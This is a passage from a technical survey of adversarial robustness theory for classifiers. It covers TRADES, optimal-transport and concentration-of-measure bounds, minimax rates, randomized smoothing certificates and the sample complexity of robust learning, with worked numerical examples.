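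TRADES minimises

E[φ(y·f(x)) + max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)].

The TRADES objective drops ψ⁻¹ and uses λ to balance its two terms. A large λ makes the second term nearly constant, so training optimises only for clean accuracy. A small λ favours functions that keep the same sign everywhere. TRADES compares the output at x′ with the network's own output at x, whereas standard adversarial training compares it with the label y. The second term therefore needs no labels, and unlabelled inputs can help to estimate it. At x′ = x the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero, so the search for the worst x′ has to start from a slightly shifted copy of x.

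For tasks with more than two classes, TRADES uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predicted class probabilities differ between the clean and perturbed inputs. *THAT* (2021) criticises this choice for tasks with many classes, because classes with near-zero probability then account for most of the penalty.

In the 2019 experiments, λ controlled the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, as intended. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the adversary could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy hardly changed. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.0% for standard adversarial training, but its clean accuracy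 was about two points lower. These figures come from attacks of 20 gradient steps, and a stronger attack could find more errors.

### The lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach

For two equally frequent classes, let M be the largest fraction of inputs that a coupling of the classes can pair within distance 2r. An adversary can force an error of at least M/2 on any classifier by moving both inputs in each such pair to their midpoint. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved that the best classifier achieves this bound, and Pydi and Jog soon gave a simpler proof.

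Their proof uses Strassen's theorem, which gives the unpaired fraction in terms of sets:

1 − M = the largest value of p₊(A) − p₋(A^2r), over all closed sets A.

Here p₊ and p₋ are the input distributions of the two classes, and A^2r is A together with everything within 2r of it. We choose a set A for which p₊(A) − p₋(A^2r) is close to its largest value, and a classifier that answers +1 at every point within r of A and −1 elsewhere. The adversary cannot move a positive input in A out of the +1 region. It can move a negative input into that region only if the input lies within r of the region, and hence within 2r of A. The adversarial error is therefore at most ½·(1 − p₊(A) + p₋(A^2r)), which we can make as close to M/2 as we like by our choice of A.

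With a finite set of points, this becomes a matching problem. An edge joins every two points of opposite classes that lie within 2r of each other, and a matching is a set of edges that share no points. By König's theorem, the number of edges in the largest matching equals the smallest number of points whose removal leaves no edges. A perturbation of size at most r can make the best classifier wrong on those points, but not on any others.

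In the Gaussian example the means are 4 apart and r = 0.5, so paired inputs can be at most 1 apart. Shifting the positive class by 1 towards the negative class brings the means to 3 apart, and the two bell curves then overlap in 2·Φ(−1.5) of their mass, the 13.4% given earlier. Shifting the positive class back pairs each negative input in the overlap with a positive input exactly 1 away. Half of 13.4% is the linear classifier's adversarial error, so no other coupling can pair more inputs.

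A more obvious pairing would shift the whole negative class onto the positive one. It has the smallest mean distance of any coupling, but every pair is 4 apart, so none counts. For the same reason, the lower bound that Pydi and Jog derive from the Wasserstein distance, ½·(1 − W₁/(2r)), is zero or negative here until r exceeds 2, by which point the true value has already reached 50%. They describe such bounds as often too loose to use.

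Bhagoji and colleagues solve the Gaussian problem for any shared covariance and for attacks measured in other norms. The adversary again shifts each class by one fixed vector that brings the means as close together as possible. Under a max-norm attack on uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance, this moves every coordinate of the mean towards zero by the attack radius, or to zero if its absolute value is less than the radius. The best classifier under this attack ignores the coordinates that become zero, even though they carry information about clean inputs. In the earlier example, where the mean is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, this result confirms that no classifier can achieve an error below 34%.

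If the classes have different variances, the best classifier changes with r even in one dimension. Pydi and Jog give the solution for two normal distributions centred at 0. If their standard deviations are 2 and 1, the best rule on clean inputs assigns x to the wide class when |x| exceeds 1.36, with an error of 33.9%. An adversary with r = 0.5 raises the error to 51.9%, which is worse than always choosing the same class. Moving the threshold to 2.35 lowers the adversarial error to 45.5%, the minimum possible, but raises the clean error to 38.9%.

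Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the matching bound for standard image datasets. The gap between this bound and the adversarial error of robustly trained networks from 2019 widened as the radius grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Part of that gap may come from the calculation, because a finite sample contains fewer close pairs than the full distribution, so the bound computed from the sample is on average too low. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the transport method with explicit bounds based on the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

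### Boundary mass

The transport result requires the two distributions, and a learner has only a sample. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, ask how low the adversarial risk can go when the classifier comes from n examples. They measure both risks from R_0*, the lowest possible clean risk. The clean excess is R_0(f) − R_0*, and the adversarial excess is R_r(f) − R_0*, which includes damage that no classifier could avoid. For every classifier and distribution,

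½·(clean excess + B_r) ≤ adversarial excess ≤ clean excess + B_r.

Unlike the boundary error in TRADES, the boundary mass B_r also counts inputs near the boundary that the classifier already gets wrong. B_r therefore does not depend on the labels, which makes it easier to bound.

The proof treats each input x separately. Let p(x) be the probability of the label +1 at x, and let u = |p(x) − ½|. Even the best classifier is wrong at x with probability ½ − u.

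If the prediction is constant within r of x, the adversary cannot change it, so the clean and adversarial excess at x are equal. The point x adds nothing to B_r, and both inequalities hold.

If the prediction changes within distance r of x, the adversary can make f output either label, so it always causes an error. The adversarial excess at x is then 1 − (½ − u) = ½ + u. The clean excess is 0 if f predicts the likelier label and 2u if it does not. Adding 1 for the boundary mass gives a sum of 1 or 1 + 2u. Since u is at most ½, ½ + u lies between half of this sum and the full sum. Averaging over x completes the proof.

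In the Gaussian example, the linear classifier has zero clean excess and B_r is 6.1%. By the theorem, the adversarial excess is between 3.0% and 6.1%, and its exact value is 4.4%. The excess is at the lower limit when both labels are equally likely near the boundary, because the classifier already gets half of those inputs wrong without perturbation. It reaches the upper limit when the labels there are certain and the classifier predicts them correctly on clean inputs.

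### How fast the adversarial excess can fall

To bound B_r for a learned classifier, Zhang, Peng and Yang make three assumptions. The inputs fill the cube [0, 1]^d with a density that is neither zero nor unbounded anywhere. The function p(x) has smoothness β, which for β ≤ 1 means that |p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖^β for some constant L. (For larger β, the condition applies to derivatives of p.) Finally, few inputs have nearly ambiguous labels:

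P(|p(x) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

With one input coordinate, the margin exponent α is 1 if p crosses ½ at a steady slope. It is ½ if p flattens out like a parabola as it crosses, because p is then close to ½ for more inputs. The theorem also requires αβ ≤ d and α·min(1, β) ≤ 1.

The minimax rate is the lowest worst-case excess that any learning method can guarantee over all such distributions. Up to constant factors, it is the sum of a sample term and an attack term. The sample term is n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), the classical rate for clean inputs. The attack term has three cases:

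- r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1;
- r·ln(e/r) if αβ = 1 and β > 1;
- r in all other cases.

With β = 1, α = ½ and d = 10, and ignoring constants, the attack term is r^(3/4), which is 0.032 at r = 0.01. The sample term is n^(−1/8), which is 0.18 for a million examples and falls to 0.032 only at 10^12 examples. With a million examples, the attack term is larger than the sample term only if r exceeds about 0.1. For a smoother problem with β = 2 and α = 1, the attack term at r = 0.01 is 0.01 and the sample term at a million examples is 0.019.

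When smoothness differs between coordinates, the sample term depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, and the attack term depends only on the lowest. If p is rough in one of ten coordinates, greater smoothness in the other nine reduces the number of examples a learner needs but does not change the order of the attack term.

The classifier that attains these rates divides the cube into cells of side h and fits a separate polynomial in each. Smaller cells give a closer fit to p but a longer boundary. For αβ < 1 and β ≤ 1, the clean excess risk due to cell size is about h^(β(1+α)). The boundary can run through cells where p is within about h^β of ½. By the margin condition, these cells have a total volume of about h^(αβ), so there are about h^(αβ−d) of them. In each cell, the points within r of the boundary occupy a volume of about r·h^(d−1). Multiplying this volume by the number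 of cells gives a boundary mass of about r·h^(αβ−1).

The two quantities balance when the cell width h satisfies h^(β+1) = r, where r is the attack radius. At β = 1 and r = 0.01, the cells should be 0.1 wide, ten times the radius. Peng and Yang found earlier that cells about as wide as the radius are enough for estimating a continuous quantity under attack.

### Erasing a region or keeping its boundary

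Even a learner who knows the distribution exactly cannot avoid the attack term. To prove this, Zhang, Peng and Yang let p vary along one coordinate and consider a short interval of width h, where p is about h^β above ½ on one part and the same amount below ½ on another. A classifier has two options on this interval.

A classifier can erase the detail by giving one answer throughout the interval. It is then wrong on a stretch of length about h, and each unit of that length adds about h^β to the clean excess risk, for a total of about h^(β+1). Or it can give both answers, which leaves a decision boundary inside the interval and a boundary mass of about r. The better option adds about the smaller of h^(β+1) and r to the risk.

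The worst distribution contains many intervals of width h = r^(1/(β+1)), the width at which both options add the same risk. The margin condition limits their total length to about h^(αβ), so there can be about h^(αβ−1) of them, each adding r to the risk. With β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.01, about three intervals of width 0.1 each add 0.01, giving an attack term of 0.032. When αβ = 1 and β > 1, there are intervals of about ln(1/r) different sizes, and each size adds r, which produces the logarithm. In the remaining cases, one interval accounts for the whole term.

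An adversary that does not react to the learned classifier does much less harm, because it cannot exploit places where the learned decision boundary is wrong. Zhang, Peng and Yang compare their result with a 2021 theorem by Xing and colleagues, in which the attack is random or depends only on the true p. The attack term in that theorem is r^(β(1+α)) for β ≤ 1, or 0.001 in the same example.

### The trade-off under a clean-risk budget

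Erasing small regions raises the clean risk, so a limit on the clean excess restricts how much a learner can erase. For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, Zhang, Peng and Yang derive the best attack term under a budget b for the clean excess:

- r^(αβ) if b is below r^(β(1+α));
- r·b^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) if b lies between r^(β(1+α)) and r^(β(1+α)/(β+1));
- r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), as without a budget, if b is larger.

With β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.01, a budget of 0.001 or less gives an attack term of 0.1. A budget of 0.01 lowers it to 0.046, and any budget above 0.032 gives the unrestricted value of 0.032.

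Whether the trade-off matters depends on the sample term, because no learner can guarantee a clean excess below it. With one input coordinate and a million examples, the sample term is 0.001. A learner with the best clean rate then has an adversarial excess of about 0.1, three times the best achievable value of 0.032. With ten coordinates the sample term is 0.18, which exceeds 0.032, so one rule can be optimal for both clean and adversarial risk until the sample reaches about 10^12 examples. Even where the trade-off exists, the penalty can be small. For one coordinate and r = n^(−1/2), the two adversarial rates are n^(−1/3) and n^(−3/8), which differ by a factor of 1.8 at a million examples. These results are worst cases over a broad class of distributions, so they do not settle the wider dispute over whether robustness makes trained networks less accurate.

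The best cell size depends on α and β, which a learner does not know. Zhang, Peng and Yang choose it by measuring each candidate's adversarial error on held-out examples, and they prove that this keeps the optimal rate when αβ < d. They also tested the method on 569 breast tumours, each described by three measurements rescaled to between 0 and 1. Averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, its test error was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for standard adversarial training of a neural network and 7.0% for TRADES, with standard errors of about 0.2 points. TRADES did not have the advantage on this small problem that it had on CIFAR-10. With only three inputs, a method based on cells also avoids the dimension penalty that would severely weaken it on images.

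### Learning algorithms that control both terms

The minimax theorems cover how many examples learning needs, but not how much computing time. In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) look for an efficient algorithm that does nearly as well as the best linear classifier when no linear classifier fits the labels perfectly. For inputs with a standard normal distribution, a linear classifier has a boundary mass of at most about 0.8·r. They also allow the broader family of subgaussian isotropic log-concave distributions, where the boundary mass is still proportional to r.

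The best earlier algorithms fit a polynomial to the labels and take its sign, which gives low clean error but does not control the boundary. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of the sign of a product of many coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the prediction flips whenever any one of them changes sign. At r = 0.01, the chance that at least one coordinate is within r of zero is 55%, while the boundary mass of a linear classifier would be below 1%.

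Their algorithm constrains the polynomial fit to limit how often random noise changes the prediction and how many inputs have predictions that disagree with most of their surroundings. It then cuts the space into four slabs and sets a separate threshold for the polynomial in each. Finally, it perturbs each input at random many times and reverses the input's prediction if too many of the perturbed copies disagree with it. The resulting classifier is not linear, but its clean risk is at most O(ε) above that of the best linear classifier, and its boundary mass is O(r + ε). Since adversarial risk is at most clean risk plus boundary mass, this bounds the adversarial risk too.

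That final step fails for more complicated classifiers. Suppose the correct prediction is −1 in a band of width r/100 and +1 on both sides. Almost every perturbed copy of an input in the band lands outside it, so the step changes the prediction in the band to +1. The resulting error is proportional to r, which is too large if r is much larger than ε.

For normally distributed inputs, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) removes the restriction to linear classifiers. Its algorithm learns a classifier whose clean error is within ε of the best among all classifiers with boundary mass at most K·r for every r. The learned classifier's own boundary mass is O(K·r). K is constant for balls, grows like √(ln m) for intersections of m half-spaces, and grows like d^(1/4) for convex sets in d dimensions.

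Lange and colleagues fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a, and require its gradient in x to be no longer than its derivative in a. Moving x by a distance r then cannot raise Q by more than increasing a from 0 to r does. So Q(x, r) is an upper limit on every value of Q(·, 0) within r of x, and Q(x, −r) is a lower limit. The algorithm enforces the gradient condition only on average, smooths Q with Gaussian noise to make up for the violations, and uses a random threshold to turn the result into a classifier. A natural alternative is to fit a polynomial while penalising the average difference between its highest and lowest values within r of each input, but computing those values exactly is NP-hard in the worst case. Lange and colleagues call TRADES a close analogue of this alternative, though TRADES only searches for the extremes by gradient steps.

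For linear classifiers, the running time and the number of examples both grow like d^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, d^(1/ε²) is 10^100. For the larger class, the exponent is K²/ε² when K·r is at most of order ε, and higher for larger radii. Lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, suggest that even a learner that ignores robustness could not reduce these requirements much.

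## Why random and worst-case perturbations differ in high dimension

In the example of two Gaussian classes, a worst-case shift reduced accuracy far more than a random shift of the same length. In 2018, several groups argued that such gaps follow from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Even if a classifier rarely errs on random inputs, almost every input can be close to one it misclassifies, whatever the classifier's architecture and training.

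Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, argued this using data simple enough to analyse exactly. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found misclassified points at a mean distance of 0.18 from its starting points. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

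The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.045 when d = 500. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever axis we choose. If a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere, an isoperimetric inequality shows that the mean distance from a point to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a cap around one pole. Even this cap extends to within 2.33/√500 = 0.10 of the equator, where most points are. In general, an error rate of q allows a mean distance of at most about −Φ⁻¹(q)/√d. For d = 500, this limit is only 0.23 even at an error rate of one in ten million.

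Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were all close to this limit. Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. On this data, a rule that compares the length of the input with 1.15 is always right, and no shift shorter than 0.15 changes its answer. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ α_i z_i² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors if all 500 coefficients α_i lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, most of them lay outside this range, although the estimated error rate was 10^(−11) or lower. At a random point the effects of the wrong coefficients average out, but an adversary can move the point along the axis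 with the worst one. When the same network was trained on new examples at every step, all its coefficients fell within the range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method gives a near-perfect robust classifier on this data from a modest sample.

### Concentration of measure

A distribution is concentrated if nearly all of it lies close to any set that has at least half the probability. The concentration function α(b) is the largest probability that can lie further than b from such a set. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that classifiers on any concentrated distribution have the same weakness as those on the spheres. Let E be the set of inputs where a classifier errs, let q be its probability, and suppose that q is greater than α(b). The proof is by contradiction:

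1. Suppose that at most half of all inputs lie within b of E.
2. The other inputs form a set S with probability at least ½, so all but α(b) of the distribution lies within b of S.
3. Since q is greater than α(b), some point of E lies within b of S. But every point of S is further than b from E.

So more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. These inputs form a set with probability above ½, so expanding it by another b′ covers all but α(b′) of the distribution.

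For many standard distributions, including the uniform distribution on a sphere and the Gaussian, α(b) is at most k₁·e^(−k₂·b²·d) when distances are scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. If a classifier's error rate stays fixed as d grows, most inputs are then within a distance of order 1/√d of a misclassified input. A classifier can avoid such nearby errors only if its error rate falls exponentially with d.

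The same argument applies to training data if we treat a sample of n examples as one point and measure the distance between two samples by the number of examples in which they differ. An inequality of Talagrand implies that if a set of samples has probability q, all but a fraction e^(−b²/n)/q of samples lie within b replacements of it. Suppose a deterministic learner misclassifies a certain test input for 1% of samples of 10,000 examples. For 99% of samples, an adversary can then cause that mistake by replacing at most 304 examples with other correctly labelled ones. This adversary substitutes new examples, whereas the one that Wang and colleagues study can only shift the existing inputs.

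Mahloujifar and colleagues count an error only where the prediction differs from the true label at the altered point, so a perfect classifier has none. Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem that covers perfect classifiers too, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate for inputs in the unit cube. Take a class whose density is nowhere above U, and a classifier that assigns less than half of the cube's volume to that class. With probability at least

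1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

the classifier either misclassifies a random input from the class or changes its prediction somewhere within ε of it. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10, and a shift of length 1 succeeds for at least 93% of inputs. In a cube with 150,528 coordinates, two random points are typically 158 apart.

### What errors under noise imply

Applying theorems of this kind requires knowing the distribution of the inputs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) avoided this difficulty in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* by studying noisy copies of a single image, which follow a Gaussian distribution by construction. They list a 2018 paper by Dohmatob as another example of this kind of theorem.

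Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction q < ½ of the noisy copies x + σg of an image x. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, of all error sets with probability q, a half-space gains the least probability when we expand it by a given distance. For a half-space, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. That component is normal with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies −σΦ⁻¹(q) away from x. Every error set therefore satisfies

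P(a noisy copy lies within t of an error) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + t/σ).

The right-hand side reaches ½ at t = −σΦ⁻¹(q), so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(q).

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 coordinates. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 0.1·√150,528 ≈ 39. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, half of the copies lie within 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 of a misclassified point, which is less than a hundredth of the length of the noise. At least 99% lie within 0.47 of one. For the median distance to be 0.5, the error rate would have to be below Φ(−5), about three in ten million. Ford and colleagues found that networks had much higher error rates. One network they trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images, but only 77.5% of new images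 with the same noise.

The inequality also bounds the boundary mass B_r from below. If inputs are standard normal and a classifier predicts each of its two classes equally often, B_r is at least 2Φ(r) − 1, the value for a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin.

The inequality applies to typical noisy copies and does not determine how far the clean image x is from an error. Suppose the classifier errs at every point more than 38.96 from x, and nowhere else. About 1% of the noisy copies land that far out, and most of the others are within 0.2 of the error region, but x is about 39 from it. If the boundary is instead flat, so that the errors fill a half-space, the same 1% error rate puts the nearest error 0.23 from x.

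Ford and colleagues tested the assumption that the decision boundary is flat by attacking networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the nearest error they found was roughly as far away as it would be with a flat boundary. With noise of σ = 0.08, one ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 from the original image, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the attack found an error 0.024 away.

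An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits did not fit the flat model. It resisted small max-norm changes, but its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.3 was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to threshold each pixel, which removes small changes but not large ones.

### Whether real images are concentrated

Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the distribution of real images is concentrated. Zhao treats the result for spheres as a warning about geometry, because images are not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension.

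Several studies have estimated the concentration function of handwritten digits and of CIFAR-10, but only at low resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how the volume that a class occupies changes with resolution, using photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the images' principal directions of variation and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λd), where d is the input dimension. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96 (d = 27,648).

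Such a small volume implies an enormous density, which makes the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues useless for these images. Its lower bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 160, and the diagonal of the cube is only 166. Attacks in the study typically needed mean squared changes that correspond to lengths of about 0.17 to 1.7 at this resolution.

The volume estimates are rough. The method needs about 30,000 images per class, and the seed collection has 300, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered versions of each by rotating, cropping and filtering. These versions probably vary less than new photographs would, which makes the boxes too small. Still, the bound would be informative at a length of 1.7 only if λ were below about 0.0003, and a bias of that size is hard to believe.

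Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to an exponentially small volume. A small volume alone does not guarantee that one exists. Their sufficient condition also requires the classes to be well separated, which is generally infeasible to check for images.

In practice, attacks needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel value as resolution increased. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust network on the seeds at most resolutions, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 0.00024 at 64 × 64 to 0.00004 at 400 × 400. But the number of coordinates grew 39-fold, so the Euclidean length of the perturbation increased from 1.7 to about 4.6.

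Geometry alone does not force the change per pixel value needed to fool a classifier to shrink as resolution rises. A classifier could average blocks of pixels until the image is 64 × 64 and then apply a network trained at that size. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attack on the full-size image would need at least as large a change per pixel value as an attack on the 64 × 64 image. The fall must therefore depend partly on how trained networks use the extra pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of it is due to the architecture and how much to the interplay of geometry and data.

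Another geometric explanation does not need the data to be concentrated. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space has many directions leading off it. A decision boundary can separate the classes well on the surface and still misclassify points just off the surface. The attacks on the spheres stayed on the surface of the data, so they did not use these directions.

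Concentration may also explain why an adversary can often choose which wrong label the network produces. In the Gaussian bound, shrinking the target region from 1% to 0.1% of the probability raises the median distance to it only from 2.33σ to 3.09σ. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks needed only slightly larger changes than untargeted ones, and that the difference narrowed as resolution increased.

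### Randomized smoothing

Good performance under noise can also be turned into a guarantee against an adversary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier h from it. The output h(x) is the label that f most often assigns to noisy copies x + σg. If f assigns this label with probability p > ½, then h gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

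R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

To prove this, fix a shift δ. The noisy copies of x + δ have the same normal distribution as those of x, moved by δ. Of all classifiers that give the label with probability p around x, we need the one that gives it least often around x + δ. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, this worst classifier gives the label on a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ, so around x + δ the label has probability

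Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The same half-space shows that no larger radius is possible if p is all we know about f.

The guarantee applies to h, not f. Suppose f errs on 1% of the noisy copies of x at σ = 0.25. At least half of those copies then lie within 0.58 of an error of f, by the isoperimetric inequality, yet h makes no error within 0.58 of x, by the smoothing theorem. An adversary could exploit a rare error of f by moving the input onto it, but in h the correct answers around that error outvote it. For a linear f with two classes, f and h are the same classifier, and R is the exact distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than that distance, and Cohen and colleagues construct an h that never changes its answer even though R is arbitrarily close to zero.

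The theorem leads to a bound on adversarial risk in terms of noisy risk, both under the 0-1 loss. Let q(x) be the probability that f mislabels a noisy copy of x. If q(x) < Φ(−r/σ), then h is correct everywhere within r of x. The average of q(x) over all inputs is the noisy risk of f, so by Markov's inequality

R_r(h) ≤ R_σ(f) / Φ(−r/σ).

With σ = 0.25 and a noisy risk of 1%, the adversarial risk of h is at most 6.3% at r = 0.25 and 44% at r = 0.5.

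For a neural network, we can only estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if f gives every copy the same label, we can only conclude that p ≥ 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to 3.8σ. In their 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

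### Training for smoothing, and the limits in the maximum norm

For the certificate to be useful, f must classify noisy images well. Training only on clean images does little to ensure this, because in high dimension the noisy images lie far from the training images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with the same noise. They justified this by showing that the average log-probability a network assigns to the correct label on noisy copies is a lower bound on the logarithm of its average probability for that label. The average probability is a smooth approximation to p, so reducing the logistic loss on noisy copies tends to raise p. Bishop's expansion does not justify this step, since it assumes small noise. Certified accuracy was lower when the training noise differed from the smoothing noise, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

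Smoothing with Gaussian noise protects poorly against an adversary who can change every coordinate slightly. A max-norm shift of size ε can have Euclidean length ε√d, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees a max-norm radius of only R/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, R = 0.58 gives 0.0015, which is less than half a brightness level on the usual 0–255 scale. A guarantee of 8 levels would require R = 12.2 and, even with p = 99%, σ = 5.2, which is five times the full range of a pixel value. A sharper analysis of Gaussian noise cannot improve these figures without more information about f, because the Euclidean ball is exactly the set of shifts that can be certified from p.

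The loss of a factor √d assumes that σ stays fixed. Higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise, because averaging a 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise's standard deviation. Cohen and colleagues use this to turn a smoothed classifier for small images into one for images with twice the height and width. The new classifier uses twice the noise and has twice the certified Euclidean radius. Because √d also doubles, the certified max-norm radius stays the same.

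### Risks between the average and the worst case

In 2018, Webb and colleagues proposed measuring the probability that a random perturbation of a given input causes no error. For Gaussian perturbations, the average of this probabilistic robustness over inputs is one minus the noisy risk. We can also set a tolerance ρ and count the inputs where random perturbations cause an error with probability above ρ. As ρ approaches zero, this criterion becomes nearly as strict as adversarial risk for perturbations of bounded size. The bound for the smoothed classifier uses a tolerance of this kind, ρ = Φ(−r/σ).

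Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and a training method from it. They write the bound in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of perturbed inputs. One favours inputs close to the original and the other favours inputs with a high loss. Substituting the definitions reduces it to Markov's inequality:

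P(error on a perturbed copy) ≤ (mean loss on perturbed copies) / (lowest loss at which an error occurs).

With the usual logarithmic loss, a network that misclassifies an input gives the correct label a probability of at most ½, so its loss on that input is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the mean loss is 0.07, the probability of error is therefore at most about 10%.

Raising this bound means lowering the average loss under Gaussian noise, which was also the goal of noise injection in the 1990s. The new method samples the noise differently. It uses noisy gradient steps to draw perturbed copies that tend to have a high loss, then weights each copy in a batch in proportion to e^(−c·loss), where c is a positive constant. With c = 1, two copies with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

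With exact sampling and very large batches, these weights would cancel the bias toward harmful perturbations, and the average gradient would point in the same direction as under plain noise. In practice neither condition is fully met, so the trained networks can differ from those trained under plain noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report that the method consistently improved probabilistic robustness in their experiments, and that adding the weights to ordinary adversarial training could also improve it.

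## How many samples low adversarial risk requires

The difference R_r(f) − R_0(f) is between two risks of one fixed network, so it does not depend on the number of training examples. Adversarial training lowers R̂_r(f), the average worst-case loss over n training examples, but the adversarial risk R_r(f) on new inputs can still be much higher.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that the second gap can be very large for photographs. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training image correctly under a max-norm attack. It classified about 87% of new images correctly without an attack and 47% with one. R_r − R_0 was therefore about 40 percentage points, and R_r − R̂_r was about 50. The same method classified around 90% of handwritten digits correctly under attack, with little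 difference between training and test images. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the 50,000 training photographs were too few.

### Two Gaussian classes and one training example

To test the idea mathematically, they again used two equally frequent Gaussian classes. This time the classes have means θ and −θ, which the learner must estimate, and a standard deviation of s in every coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The standard deviation s may be as large as c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c.

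One example (x, y) is enough for a linear classifier with weight vector w = yx to have a low clean error. This vector equals θ plus noise of size s in every coordinate, so it may be a very poor estimate of any single coordinate. But on a new input, the contributions of θ add up to about d, while the errors partly cancel and total about s²√d, or c²·d. For small c, the clean error is at most 1% with high probability.

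A max-norm attack lowers the score by r·Σ|w_j|, so errors in different coordinates of w add up rather than cancel. With n examples, the natural estimate w is the average of the vectors y_i·x_i, which has noise of size s/√n in each coordinate. While that noise is much larger than 1, Σ|w_j| is about 0.8·d·s/√n. The attack then cancels the useful part of the score, which is d, unless n exceeds about 0.64·r²s². This threshold grows like r²√d.

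Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, s = 6 and r = 0.25. The classifier trained on one example has a clean error of about 0.3% and an adversarial error of about 72%. Training on five examples brings the adversarial error below 1%. With d = 100 million and s = 60, one example still gives a clean error of about 0.3%, but about 170 examples are needed for an adversarial error of 1%.

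Schmidt and colleagues prove that this classifier has an adversarial error of at most 1%, with high probability, if

- n ≥ 1, for r ≤ ¼·d^(−1/4);
- n ≥ c₂·r²√d, for r between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼.

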